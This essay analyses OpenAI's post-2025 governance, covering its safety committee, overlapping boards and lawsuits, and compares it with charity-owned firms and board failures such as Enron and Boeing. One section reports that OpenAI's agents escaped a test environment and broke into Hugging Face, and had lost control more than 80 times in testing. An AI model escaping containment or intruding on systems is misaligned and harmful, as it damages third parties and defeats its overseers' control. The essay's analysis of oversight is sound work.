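The nonprofit can also call on the company's research, models and employees without paying for them. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, its board decides. This could be more important than it looks, because part-time directors can hardly check the work of a company with thousands of employees, and the committee could use the provision to get employees who can check it.

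The attorneys general also arranged to be kept informed. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's committees must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a serious reduction in the rights of its special shares or a move out of California. Bonta may hire experts to examine the proposal at OpenAI's expense. He has no veto, so if he objected he would have to go to court, with about three weeks to prepare.

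Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement alone, but it sets no penalty for a breach. A judge could easily establish whether OpenAI had seated a director or sent a notice, and could presumably order it to do so. A bad safety decision would be much harder to correct, because the committee has the power to halt a release but no stated duty to use it. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee, for commercial reasons, let OpenAI release a dangerous model, because the nonprofit's directors would then have breached their fiduciary duties. But an attorney general would have to prove that motive, or gross carelessness. The business judgment rule would probably protect a committee that had read the test results and judged them wrongly.

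### The same people on two boards

Critics mainly object that the nonprofit supervises a company run by nearly the same directors. When the deal closed, the nonprofit's board had eight members, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. If they thought mainly as company directors, the nonprofit's right to replace them would be a weak check, since they would have to use it against themselves.

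OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. The argument has some merit, since a wholly separate nonprofit board would know less about the company and so might check its executives less. The attorneys general accepted the overlap but required that the shared directors receive annual training on their duties in each role and that a majority of the company's board be independent. Neither safeguard is very strong, because the company's own compliance officer helps give the training and its board decides which of its members count as independent.

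The two directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board could still decide a close vote. By autumn 2026 that board had 11 members, and the other nine, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If four of those nine wanted to dismiss him as chief executive, they would lose on the company's board by five votes to four. On the nonprofit's board, however, the two separate directors could join them to make a majority of six to five, which could replace the company directors who had refused (assuming that simple majorities suffice). If six or more of the shared directors supported Altman, the separate directors could not change the outcome. They would also be outnumbered if the rest of the nonprofit's board wanted to narrow the safety committee's authority, although OpenAI would have to tell California first.

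Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the nonprofit may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that investors could use this power to remove directors for prioritizing the mission. That would be difficult at present. When the deal closed, the nonprofit held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If each share carries one vote, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would take about 90% of all the other shares, which is impossible without Microsoft. The nonprofit would also choose the replacement. The risk would grow if the company sold many new shares and the nonprofit's portion shrank. If enough investors agreed, they could then remove three of nine directors, wait a year and remove three more, which would presumably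 make the remaining directors warier of opposing them.

None of the conditions addresses the employees' shares or Microsoft's rights to the technology, which gave the 2023 revolt its force. The attorneys general strengthened the nonprofit's formal authority, which had already been more than enough to dismiss Altman, but left most of the sources of real authority unchanged.

### The nonprofit's $130 billion interest in success

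The nonprofit's 26% stake made it one of the richest charities in the world. The nonprofit also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price exceeds that level, the more shares the nonprofit gets. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, presents this as good for the mission because the more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit will have for philanthropy.

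The same arrangement makes caution expensive for the nonprofit. At the end of 2025, its shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year. If halting a release lowered the share price by just 1%, the nonprofit would lose about $1.4 billion on paper, more than thirty times its grants for the year. The safety committee's members know about such potential losses, although they have to ignore them when making decisions.

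According to Not For Private Gain, the warrant in particular could bias the committee towards speed. That seems right for a long halt to development, which might prevent a tenfold rise in the share price. It is less convincing for a delay of a few months, because the warrant depends on the price at the end of 15 years, and a serious accident could reduce that price far more than a late release would.

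### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk was already suing OpenAI while the attorneys general negotiated. His central claim was breach of charitable trust. A recipient who accepts property given for a stated charitable purpose must use it for that purpose. Musk claimed that he had made his donations to OpenAI on such terms, and that OpenAI had broken the trust by turning itself into a business for private profit.

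OpenAI denied this. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta responding to a petition by other critics, OpenAI (2025) noted that Musk was litigating some of the same arguments and said that many of them "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

No court has decided which side was right. On May 18, 2026, after the trial at which the former directors testified, an advisory jury, whose findings do not bind the judge, found that Musk had brought the charitable-trust claim too late. So the verdict did not address whether the donations had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or what a court could have done about a breach after investors had put in billions. An appeal would have to overturn the finding on timing before it could revive any of these questions.

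Time limits are awkward for claims of this kind, because an organisation can move away from its purpose gradually. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, took successive investments from Microsoft and recapitalised in 2025. Someone who sues at the first step may have little evidence of betrayal, but may be too late to sue over the decisive step if they wait for strong evidence. The attorneys general avoided this problem by acting before the recapitalisation closed. But they settled by agreement, so there was again no ruling on what a duty to humanity requires of OpenAI's directors.

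### A second separate director

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board as the second separate director on September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the one-year deadline. It also put him on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He also advises the US government on AI safety.

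The critical review *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment satisfied the agreement but describes it as the bare minimum. California's text is slightly stricter than the review suggests, since it requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, OpenAI should have moved an existing director off the company's board instead of recruiting a new one. Delaware's version only requires two separate directors by the deadline, which OpenAI clearly had. The choice made some difference to the balance between shared and separate directors. In July the OpenAI Foundation had added two business leaders, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, to both boards, so the number of shared directors rose from seven to nine while separate ones rose from one to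 two.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, but stressed how uncertain these numbers were. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, though he was encouraged that the committee's other members took it seriously. He listed slowing development among the steps companies could take. However, he is only one member of the committee, and the agreement does not let him slow development by himself.

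### The agent incidents and California's lawsuit

By then, the committee had faced an obvious occasion to use its powers. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, around the start of September. The committee has the final say on releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

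The committee is not publicly known to have stopped or delayed a release, before or after that summer. This is weak evidence that it never has, since it could have demanded changes in private and allowed the release once it got them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee works quietly or approves everything. Not For Private Gain had asked the attorneys general to require written records of the committee's reasons, made at the time of each important decision, which would help the attorneys general tell the difference.

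A power over releases would not have prevented the attack, because the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. Better information for directors might not have helped either, since Kolter's right to see what the directors see is of little use if the executives do not know. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, that OpenAI had missed or ignored warning signs for weeks. He notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

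Bonta brought the suit under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint's first page does not cite the charity statute behind the 2025 agreement, and Bonta could bring claims of this type against a company with no charitable parent. The agreement did not prevent the suit, because it expressly preserved both sides' rights in other litigation. The defendants are the company and the nonprofit, which puts Bonta in the odd position of seeking civil penalties from a charity whose assets his office is supposed to protect.

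The complaint also casts doubt on how much the agreed meetings achieved. Bonta had a right to regular talks with senior people and to "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, yet he issued subpoenas, and he says OpenAI answered them with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. He does report one substantial admission by OpenAI, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also quotes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" that he attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The words match Christiano's statement on joining the board.

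OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests unreleased models and to give up profits from the practices he objects to. The order would bind the company whether or not its directors agreed, and would apply to development work that the safety committee's published powers may not cover. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and he still has to prove his case.

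## Charities that own valuable companies: Hershey, Hughes and Novo Nordisk

Charities controlled large companies long before the OpenAI Foundation existed. Kurie's *From Chocolate to ChatGPT* compares the foundation with the trust behind the Hershey chocolate company. Three groups in charge of valuable businesses each lost a fight over control: Hershey's trustees, the committee that ran Howard Hughes's medical charity, and the board of the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk.

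| | Hershey | Hughes | Novo Nordisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | Trustees with 77% of the company's votes | A committee that claimed its dead founder's powers | The company's board |
| Opponent who won | Pennsylvania's attorney general | Delaware's attorney general | The foundation that controls the company |
| Means | A court order and public pressure | A ruling on who controlled the charity | 77% of the votes |
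| Time taken | 54 days in 2002 | More than five years, to January 1984 | 24 days in 2025 |

### Hershey: an attorney general stops a sale

Milton Hershey set up a trust to fund a boarding school for poor children. By 2002 the trust owned 32% of the chocolate company and held 77% of the votes, because its shares carried extra votes. Those shares made up 57% of the trust's $5.8 billion in assets, according to Klick and Sitkoff's day-by-day account of the dispute, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008).

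Trustees normally have a duty to spread their investments, and a few bad years for one company could have hurt the school. The trustees therefore decided to sell the controlling stake. Education Week (2002) quotes them as saying they had "fiduciary responsibilities to diversify and protect the assets of the trust". In December 2001, the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had reportedly urged them to diversify, though not to sell the company.

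The plan became public on July 25, 2002, and people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. Fisher, the Republican candidate for governor that November, and his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell, both publicly opposed the sale. On August 12 Fisher asked the Orphans' Court, which supervises trusts, to require its approval for any sale, and on August 23 he asked it to freeze the process in the meantime. The judge heard the request on September 3 and granted it the next day. The order, reproduced in the appeal decision *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, barred the trustees from any agreement that "would or could commit" them to a sale.

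The two sides disagreed about whom the trust was for. Fisher's office argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that harms the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a charity achieves its stated purpose, and that the deed named only the school. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* says Fisher and the courts turned the deed and basic trust law "upside down". An attorney general who wanted a charity to put safety ahead of money could use Fisher's argument. Jones suggests in *Enterprise Foundations* that attorneys general could in theory make OpenAI's nonprofit run the company for the public's benefit at the expense of profit.

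Newspapers reported that legal experts expected Fisher to lose on appeal. He won four to one, but the appeal judges asked only whether the trial judge had any apparently reasonable grounds for a temporary order. No court finally decided whether the trustees owed anything to the town.

The trustees had given up on a sale the night before that ruling. On September 17 they met for ten hours and rejected every bid by ten votes to seven. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley had offered $12.5 billion for the company and promised to keep the local factories open, and Nestlé and Cadbury had jointly offered $10.5 billion. The injunction stopped the trustees from accepting Wrigley's offer that night, but they could have waited for the appeal. That morning the Wall Street Journal had reported that most of them still wanted to explore a sale. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard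 at his home. Public hostility probably did at least as much as the court order to change their minds.

In November Fisher announced that ten of the 17 trustees would step down, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale, and that four new trustees from central Pennsylvania would join. The judge had criticised the board as too large and too "distant and disconnected" from the charity's work.

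Fisher got his injunction 12 days after asking for it, so the 21 days' notice that OpenAI owes California before a change of control might give a court enough time to freeze the deal. But a sale is unusually easy to freeze, because it needs a buyer, and nobody will pay $12.5 billion for a company whose controlling shares the trustees cannot legally sell. An order to stop training a model would be harder to enforce, because executives would not need a buyer to continue, and the judge would need a way to check whether they had stopped.

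Fisher's motives were at least partly political. Advertisements in his campaign for governor claimed that he had saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs, though he lost by almost ten percentage points. But his opponent, Rendell, took the same side, so a less ambitious attorney general might have felt the same pressure. Hershey's workers could vote in Pennsylvania, unlike the poor children who might one day attend the school. The attorneys general of California and Delaware likewise answer to their own states' voters rather than to humanity as a whole.

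Without Fisher, opponents of the sale had no obvious way to challenge it in court. The school's alumni association wanted the trustees removed, but in 2006 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court confirmed that the association had no standing (the legal right to bring a case) to sue them. If Fisher had decided that selling was a sensible way to diversify, a judge might never have heard the objections.

Pennsylvania's legislature soon strengthened the attorney general's position. A law signed on November 6, 2002, requires charitable trustees to consider how their investment decisions affect the community. If the attorney general challenges the sale of a controlling stake like the one in Hershey, the trustees must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the sale is necessary.

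### What blocking the sale cost

Klick and Sitkoff used an event study, which estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's share price. They measured how Hershey's shares had moved with the wider market over 100 trading days, and used this to predict the return on the day of the news. The abnormal return is the difference between the actual and predicted returns.

On July 25 the shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30, an abnormal return of 25.5%, or 22.6% if the prediction also takes account of three competitors' shares. On September 18, after the trustees abandoned the sale, the shares fell from $73.81 to $65.00, an abnormal return of nearly −12%. To check whether Hershey's price often moved this much, Klick and Sitkoff repeated the calculation for 600 randomly chosen days, and both movements stood out clearly.

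Klick and Sitkoff interpret the jump as evidence of agency costs, the losses that arise when people manage something for others less well than they could. With 77% of the votes, the trustees could have made the company do anything that would raise its value. If they had been doing so, news that they were giving up control should not have raised the share price. Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders $2.7 billion in total. They put the trust's share of that loss at about $850 million, or $67,000 for each resident of Hershey.

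These dollar figures are somewhat too high. Klick and Sitkoff applied the 25.5% rise to the company's market value after the jump instead of its value before. The corrected loss is about $2.2 billion, including about $700 million for the trust. Some of the jump may also have reflected hopes that a buyer would overpay. Klick and Sitkoff point out that the trust would have gained as much from that as from better management. But the buyer's shareholders would have lost, which weakens Klick and Sitkoff's further claim that society as a whole was poorer by the full amount.

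The main objection to the study is that the trust had purposes other than getting the best price. The judge noted that the trust's income had always exceeded the school's expenses, and found the sale "excessive and unnecessary for any foreseeable needs of the Trust". Klick and Sitkoff accept that another $850 million would not have changed the school's ability to pay for its daily operations. The school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963, so the money would have helped poor children only if the trustees had decided to teach more of them. August Memmi, a local official, told Florida Trend in an interview about the study that the town would lose its identity without the company.

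A share price cannot measure that loss. But the deed did not require the trustees to preserve the town's identity, and blocking the sale did not secure the town's jobs, since the company itself announced layoffs in 2007. The trust also remained exposed to the risk that had worried the trustees in 2002. In 2016 the company still made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investment holdings, according to Lincoln Daily News.

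One trust is weak evidence about charities in general. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) points to many highly successful companies that self-appointing boards have long controlled completely. The meaning of a price jump also depends on the charity's purpose. Hershey's trust existed to pay for a school, so a low share price cost it money with no obvious benefit to the pupils. If a charity existed to keep an AI company cautious, the company's shares might jump on news of the charity's departure because the charity had succeeded in restraining the company.

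### Hughes: a charity without a trustee

In 1953 the industrialist Howard Hughes founded the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and gave it all the shares of Hughes Aircraft, a defence contractor. By 1982 the company had about 64,300 employees and annual sales of $4.4 billion. The institute's charter put a trustee in control. Hughes was the only trustee and could name his successors, but he died in 1976 without naming any.

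The executive committee that had been managing the institute for Hughes now claimed control of it, citing a 20-word sentence in the bylaws that gave the committee the trustee's powers whenever there was no trustee. In 1978 Delaware's attorney general and William Lummis, who administered Hughes's estate in the state, asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a new trustee. The committee responded by using the disputed powers to amend the charter and abolish the position of trustee, in an attempt to make the lawsuit pointless.

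The court dismissed Lummis from the case in 1979 because only the attorney general could sue to enforce a charitable trust. The attorney general then had to prove that Hughes had never approved the sentence. This was difficult because Hughes had lived in seclusion and dealt with his own executives through aides, mostly by word of mouth. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1984), the committee had adopted a similar clause in 1968 without telling Hughes. He was furious when he found out, and in 1970 he had those bylaws revoked and forced two of the committee's three members to resign. Hughes's lawyer, who also sat on the committee, drafted the new sentence in 1971, about two weeks after Hughes had signed a resolution adopting the bylaws. Nobody could remember Hughes agreeing to the addition, and the judge concluded that he probably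 never had.

The committee also argued that it had inherited Hughes's authority because it was the only governing body left. The judge rejected this too. Hughes had let the committee manage the institute as his agent, but he had kept control of the institute, including the right to choose its managers, and the committee did not become his successor when he died. The charter amendment was therefore void, and the court would have to fill the vacant position of trustee.

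The judge described this as an "unwanted, and perhaps undesirable, duty". He decided to appoint several trustees, partly because there was evidence that Hughes would have preferred a group and partly because the judge did not think a court should give one person such power. He was willing to consider Lummis, the committee's two remaining members and four outsiders the committee had planned to add, including a former chairman of the chemical company DuPont. The court then appointed a new board, which sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors in 1985.

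Court appointment is a powerful remedy, since it changed who controlled a major defence contractor without anyone buying a share. But the judge could use it because the position was vacant. He did not find that the committee had managed the institute badly, and the attorney general would have found it much harder to win a case based on poor management alone.

The remedy was also slow. The committee stayed in charge for almost eight years after Hughes's death, and the judge left it there until he could choose the trustees. If two groups claimed control of the only AGI developer, the executives already running it could probably finish the disputed work before a court decided between them. A charter could reduce this risk by naming successors in advance and forbidding amendments while the controlling position is vacant.

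Political ambition is a less likely explanation in Delaware than in Pennsylvania, because the case outlasted the attorney general who began it. It carried one attorney general's name in 1979 and another's in 1984. But Delaware was not entirely neutral at the start, since the original complaint asked the court to give control to Lummis.

### Novo Nordisk: a foundation replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic, according to Asianet Newsable. The foundation owns only a little over a quarter of the company's capital, because most of its shares carry extra votes.

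In 2025 the foundation and the company's board disagreed about who should sit on the board. Novo Nordisk (2025) said on October 21 that the directors wanted to add a few new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". Since the foundation had the votes, the board called a shareholders' meeting to elect replacements. Chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and the five other independent directors declined to stand again. The only directors left were Kasim Kutay, who runs the foundation's investment company, and four employee representatives.

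At the meeting on November 14, shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair, along with three other new directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Sørensen already chaired the foundation and had once been the company's chief executive.

The foundation did not have to prove misconduct or go to court, and the directors gave way before anyone voted. Lund and his colleagues were part-time directors, and their departure, unlike Altman's from OpenAI, was unlikely to make staff leave too. The foundation was not trying to dismiss the chief executive either, since Novo Nordisk had replaced him earlier that year. So the case is good evidence that an owner with a majority of votes can defeat a board, but weaker evidence that it can defeat an executive on whom the company depends.

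Some of the other investors objected. Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* reports that Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, abstained and that CalSTRS, a pension fund for California's teachers, voted against the new directors. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, had recommended abstaining. The other shareholders together had only 23% of the votes, so they could not have outvoted the foundation.

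The change had a plausible business reason. Fortune (2025) reports that the foundation praised Sørensen's experience when he joined the board as an observer, and a chair who knows the company well may be harder for its managers to mislead. But he now leads both the company's board and the foundation that can replace it, an overlap much like the one at OpenAI. He has said he will stay at most three years. If the company does badly under him before then, the foundation's other board members will have to decide whether to remove their own chair from the company's board.

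## Enron, Theranos and Boeing: boards that did not check their executives

OpenAI's directors lost a dispute with their chief executive, and Novo Nordisk's lost one with their owner. Many other boards fail because they never challenge their leaders. A captured board does not check the executives it oversees because it depends on them for its seats, information or rewards. Enron's directors took rewards from the company, Theranos's could be removed by its founder at will, and Boeing's had no regular source of information on whether its aircraft were safe.

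### Enron: directors who did not ask

Enron, an energy trader, ranked as the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt on December 2, 2001. Its directors were well qualified. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, had been dean of Stanford's business school and a professor of accounting, and several others understood complex finance well. The best account of what the directors knew is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), based on interviews with 13 directors and more than a million pages of documents.

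The directors' worst decision was to let Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, run private partnerships, known as LJM, that would buy assets from Enron and so improve its published accounts. As finance chief, he had a duty to seek a high price for Enron, but as manager and part-owner of the partnerships he would want a low one. Enron's code of conduct banned this arrangement unless the chief executive found that it would not harm the company. Kenneth Lay, the chief executive and chairman, gave permission and asked the board to ratify it.

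Enron's rules did not require the board's approval. The idea of seeking it may have come from the auditor, Arthur Andersen, where one accountant asked in an email why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve such a scheme. A colleague agreed that the scheme was a bad idea and said Andersen would insist on the board's approval. So Andersen was counting on the directors as a safeguard, while the directors felt reassured because Andersen had not objected.

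| Date | What reached the directors | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| February 7, 1999 | Andersen rated several accounting practices as high risk | Asked for no change and no second opinion |
| June 28, 1999 | A request to let Fastow run the first partnership, faxed three days earlier | Approved it by telephone, in a one-hour meeting that also covered a stock split and a new corporate jet |
| October 1999 | A request for a second partnership | Approved it, with one officer to check its deals |
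| May 2000 | News that the second partnership had brought Enron over $2 billion in six months, and that Fastow spent three hours a week on it | Did not ask how |
| October 2000 | A request for a third partnership | Approved it, and ordered extra reviews of the deals and of Fastow's earnings |
| October 8, 2001 | News of an $800 million charge and of an unnamed employee's warning | Mostly left thinking the company was on track |
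| October 23, 2001 | Fastow's admission that he had made $45 million | Put him on leave the next day |

The reviews were weak. In February 2000 the audit committee spent 15 to 30 minutes on a single sheet that described eight deals in at most ten words each. The approval forms for the deals were only a few pages long, but no member asked to see one. Directors assumed that Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, was also checking the deals; he later testified that he had not known he was supposed to. One director received the second partnership's prospectus in the post, with an invitation to invest, and threw it away unread. The prospectus named two of Fastow's subordinates as fellow managers, and neither had the board's permission.

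The review of Fastow's earnings went no better. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, twice asked an Enron official for the outside income of all the top officers, without naming Fastow, because he did not want to start gossip. The official never supplied the figures, and LeMaistre let the matter drop for a year. When the Wall Street Journal reported that Fastow had made millions, LeMaistre and another director telephoned him. Fastow told them the total, and LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes.

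The board therefore had enough power to stop Fastow all along, and used it within a day of learning what he had earned. Getting such information can take a board more effort than it is worth, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, but Enron's directors could have got it by making a phone call or reading a few pages.

Money may explain part of their reluctance. Enron paid each director about $350,000 a year in cash and shares, more than twice the average at large American companies. One director, John Urquhart, earned another $493,914 as a consultant in 2000. Enron and Lay had given nearly $600,000 in five years to a Texas cancer centre where two directors, including LeMaistre, had served as president. The Senate subcommittee found that most of the outside directors had ties of this kind. Some were small, and they probably did not all sway votes. Trust probably mattered as much. Several directors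 were close to Lay, and directors could remember only two dissents in many years and did not routinely meet without managers present.

The directors blamed managers and auditors for hiding the truth, with some justification. In August 2001 an employee, Sherron Watkins, wrote to Lay that she was "incredibly nervous" about accounting scandals. Lay took part in the board's discussion of her warning in October but apparently did not tell the outside directors what she had said about the accounts. Andersen's version of its 1999 briefing also deserves some suspicion, because it came from lawyers while the firm faced a criminal trial. Jaedicke did not recall hearing that Enron's practices "push limits". But every issue on the surviving handout from that meeting is marked high risk in at least one respect.

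### Theranos: famous directors and a founder with the votes

Theranos, a blood-testing company, had a more famous board. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, its directors at various times included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, and two former senators, Sam Nunn and Bill Frist. Frist had been a heart surgeon, but the other three had made their careers in diplomacy, economics and politics, which did not prepare them to judge whether a blood test worked.

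Theranos's blood-testing technology did not work as advertised, and in March 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused the company of a "massive fraud" (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Investors had valued Theranos at $9 billion four years earlier. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, was both chief executive and chair of the board. According to the SEC's complaint (2018), she received shares with extra votes between 2013 and 2015, which gave her "almost complete voting control". If the directors had dismissed her, she could have replaced them and taken her job back.

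A director with expertise in laboratory medicine might have asked to compare Theranos's results with those of an ordinary laboratory, but could not have removed Holmes. That director would have had to resign in public or go to a regulator. The SEC eventually took away Holmes's control through a settlement, announced alongside its charges, in which she agreed to convert her special shares into ordinary ones and to stay out of the management of public companies for ten years. She neither admitted nor denied the allegations, though in 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors. The SEC's case was about what Holmes told investors, so it is weak evidence of what her directors asked or understood.

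An AGI developer would have good reasons to want statesmen on its board. They reassure governments, and a former secretary of state may be better than a computer scientist at saying no to a president. But they would have to rely on others to judge whether a safety test was sound.

### Boeing and the duty to watch for central risks

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Stockholders sued the directors in Delaware for failing to oversee safety.

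They relied on the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 case about a health-care company. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, and they must heed the reports. Delaware's courts treat a breach of this duty as disloyalty, so a company's charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for it.

Such claims seldom succeed, and the judge in the original case thought this might be the hardest theory in corporate law to win on. Stockholders have to show that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they knowingly ignored its warnings. Directors who sincerely tried to set up a system have a good defence even if the system was bad. Stockholders must also set out detailed facts before they can question any witnesses, so they usually rely on whatever minutes and board papers they can get from the company.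 The claim belongs to the company, so its board would normally decide whether to bring it. Stockholders can sue without the board's approval if they show that at least half of the directors could not decide impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves.

The Boeing stockholders met that test in September 2021, largely because evidence of safety oversight was missing from the board's papers. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the board set aside no regular time to discuss it. No rule required managers to bring safety problems to the directors, so managers reported what they chose to. After the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and started no inquiry of their own. Boeing argued that it had worked closely with its regulator, the Federal Aviation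 Administration, but the judge did not accept this as a substitute for the board's own oversight.

The judge had to assume that the stockholders' allegations were true, as courts do at this stage, and the allegations never went to trial. The directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, because the claim belonged to the company.

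In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021) place the decision in a series of recent cases in which the same court let such claims go ahead after a product-safety disaster. In a 2019 case, the directors of an ice cream company had no system for hearing about food safety. Loss of control over an AI system is at least as central to an AGI developer as crashes are to Boeing, so its directors would be foolish to leave the subject off their agenda. But the duty is easy to satisfy. A committee that received a safety report every quarter, read it and asked some questions would probably be protected, even if they were the wrong questions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee makes a claim like the one against Boeing harder to win, even if it never halts a release.

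The duty also does little to stop a disaster in progress. The Boeing ruling came two and a half years after the second crash. If governments owned an AGI project, there would be no stockholders to sue its board.

### Why boards drift towards the chief executive

The Enron, Theranos and Boeing cases are famous because they were failures, so they cannot show how often executives capture their boards or what usually causes it, but economists have studied both questions.

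Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, present a mathematical model in which the chief executive bargains with the directors over who joins the board. The directors judge the executive's ability from the company's results and may investigate further. If they think a replacement would do better, they dismiss the executive. Otherwise the two sides negotiate over pay and new directors. If the board believes its chief executive is worth $100 million more to the company than the best available replacement, the executive can demand part of that value and take some of it as friendlier directors, who are less likely to look hard at later mistakes. In the model, boards therefore become less independent after success and more independent after failure.

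This result is troubling for AGI because a chief executive who had just led the only successful project would seem nearly irreplaceable, and could ask for a weaker board just when a strong one was most needed. A charter that gave the chief executive no part in choosing directors would remove the most direct way to weaken the board, although the executive could still threaten to leave.

In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen looked for this kind of drift in data on about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010. They calculated the share of each board's directors who had joined after the chief executive took office, which averaged a little under half. Where the share was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results, and their pay was higher without being more closely tied to performance. Directors who were formally independent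 but had joined after the chief executive did not seem to be effective monitors. The share of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive predicted monitoring better than the usual count of independent directors.

One objection is that successful executives stay longer, so more of their directors will have arrived after them, and a board may have good reason to forgive one bad year after many good ones. Coles and colleagues allow for length of tenure in their analysis, which answers part of this objection but probably not all of it. The measure is also crude. It would count Paul Christiano as co-opted because he joined OpenAI's board after Altman became chief executive, even though he publicly warned on joining that the industry was not on track. It would also have missed much of the trouble at Enron, where the heads of the executive, finance, audit and compensation committees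 had all been directors since 1985, a year before Lay became chairman.

### How many technical experts

A board's independence can also discourage the chief executive from sharing information. Adams and Ferreira (2007) point out in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* that directors both advise and supervise, and need the same information for both. In their model, a chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice but is more likely to be overruled. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that good advice is worth 10 to the executive and being overruled is a loss of 20. If a strict board would overrule a fully disclosed plan 70% of the time, the expected loss from disclosure is 14, more than the advice is worth, so the executive says little. If a friendly board would overrule it only 30% of the time, the expected loss is 6, so the executive discloses the plan. Shareholders can therefore be better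 off with the friendlier board.

Some evidence suggests that a board's insiders and its access to information matter. Coles, Daniel and Naveen found in *Boards: Does One Size Fit All?* (2008) that among companies that spend heavily on research, those with more insiders on the board had higher market values relative to their assets. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas studied companies that had to add outside directors under new American rules. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where they could not. An AGI developer spends most of its money on research and is very hard for outsiders to understand.

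But these studies measure value to shareholders, and a board that restrained a dangerous project might well reduce that value. A friendly board also cannot count on candour. Enron's directors were very friendly to Lay, and he still did not tell them what Watkins had written. The argument for a friendly board also depends on the chief executive controlling what the board learns. Directors could get much of an insider's knowledge without giving any insider a vote if the head of safety reported to them in person and only they could dismiss that official.

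None of this research specifies how many experts a board needs. One is probably too few, since the other directors could not tell whether a lone expert's warning was right. Three experts on a board of nine could check one another's reading of the test results and would need only two more votes for a majority. A board of mostly AI researchers would have less experience of law and government, and might share the executives' enthusiasm for the work.

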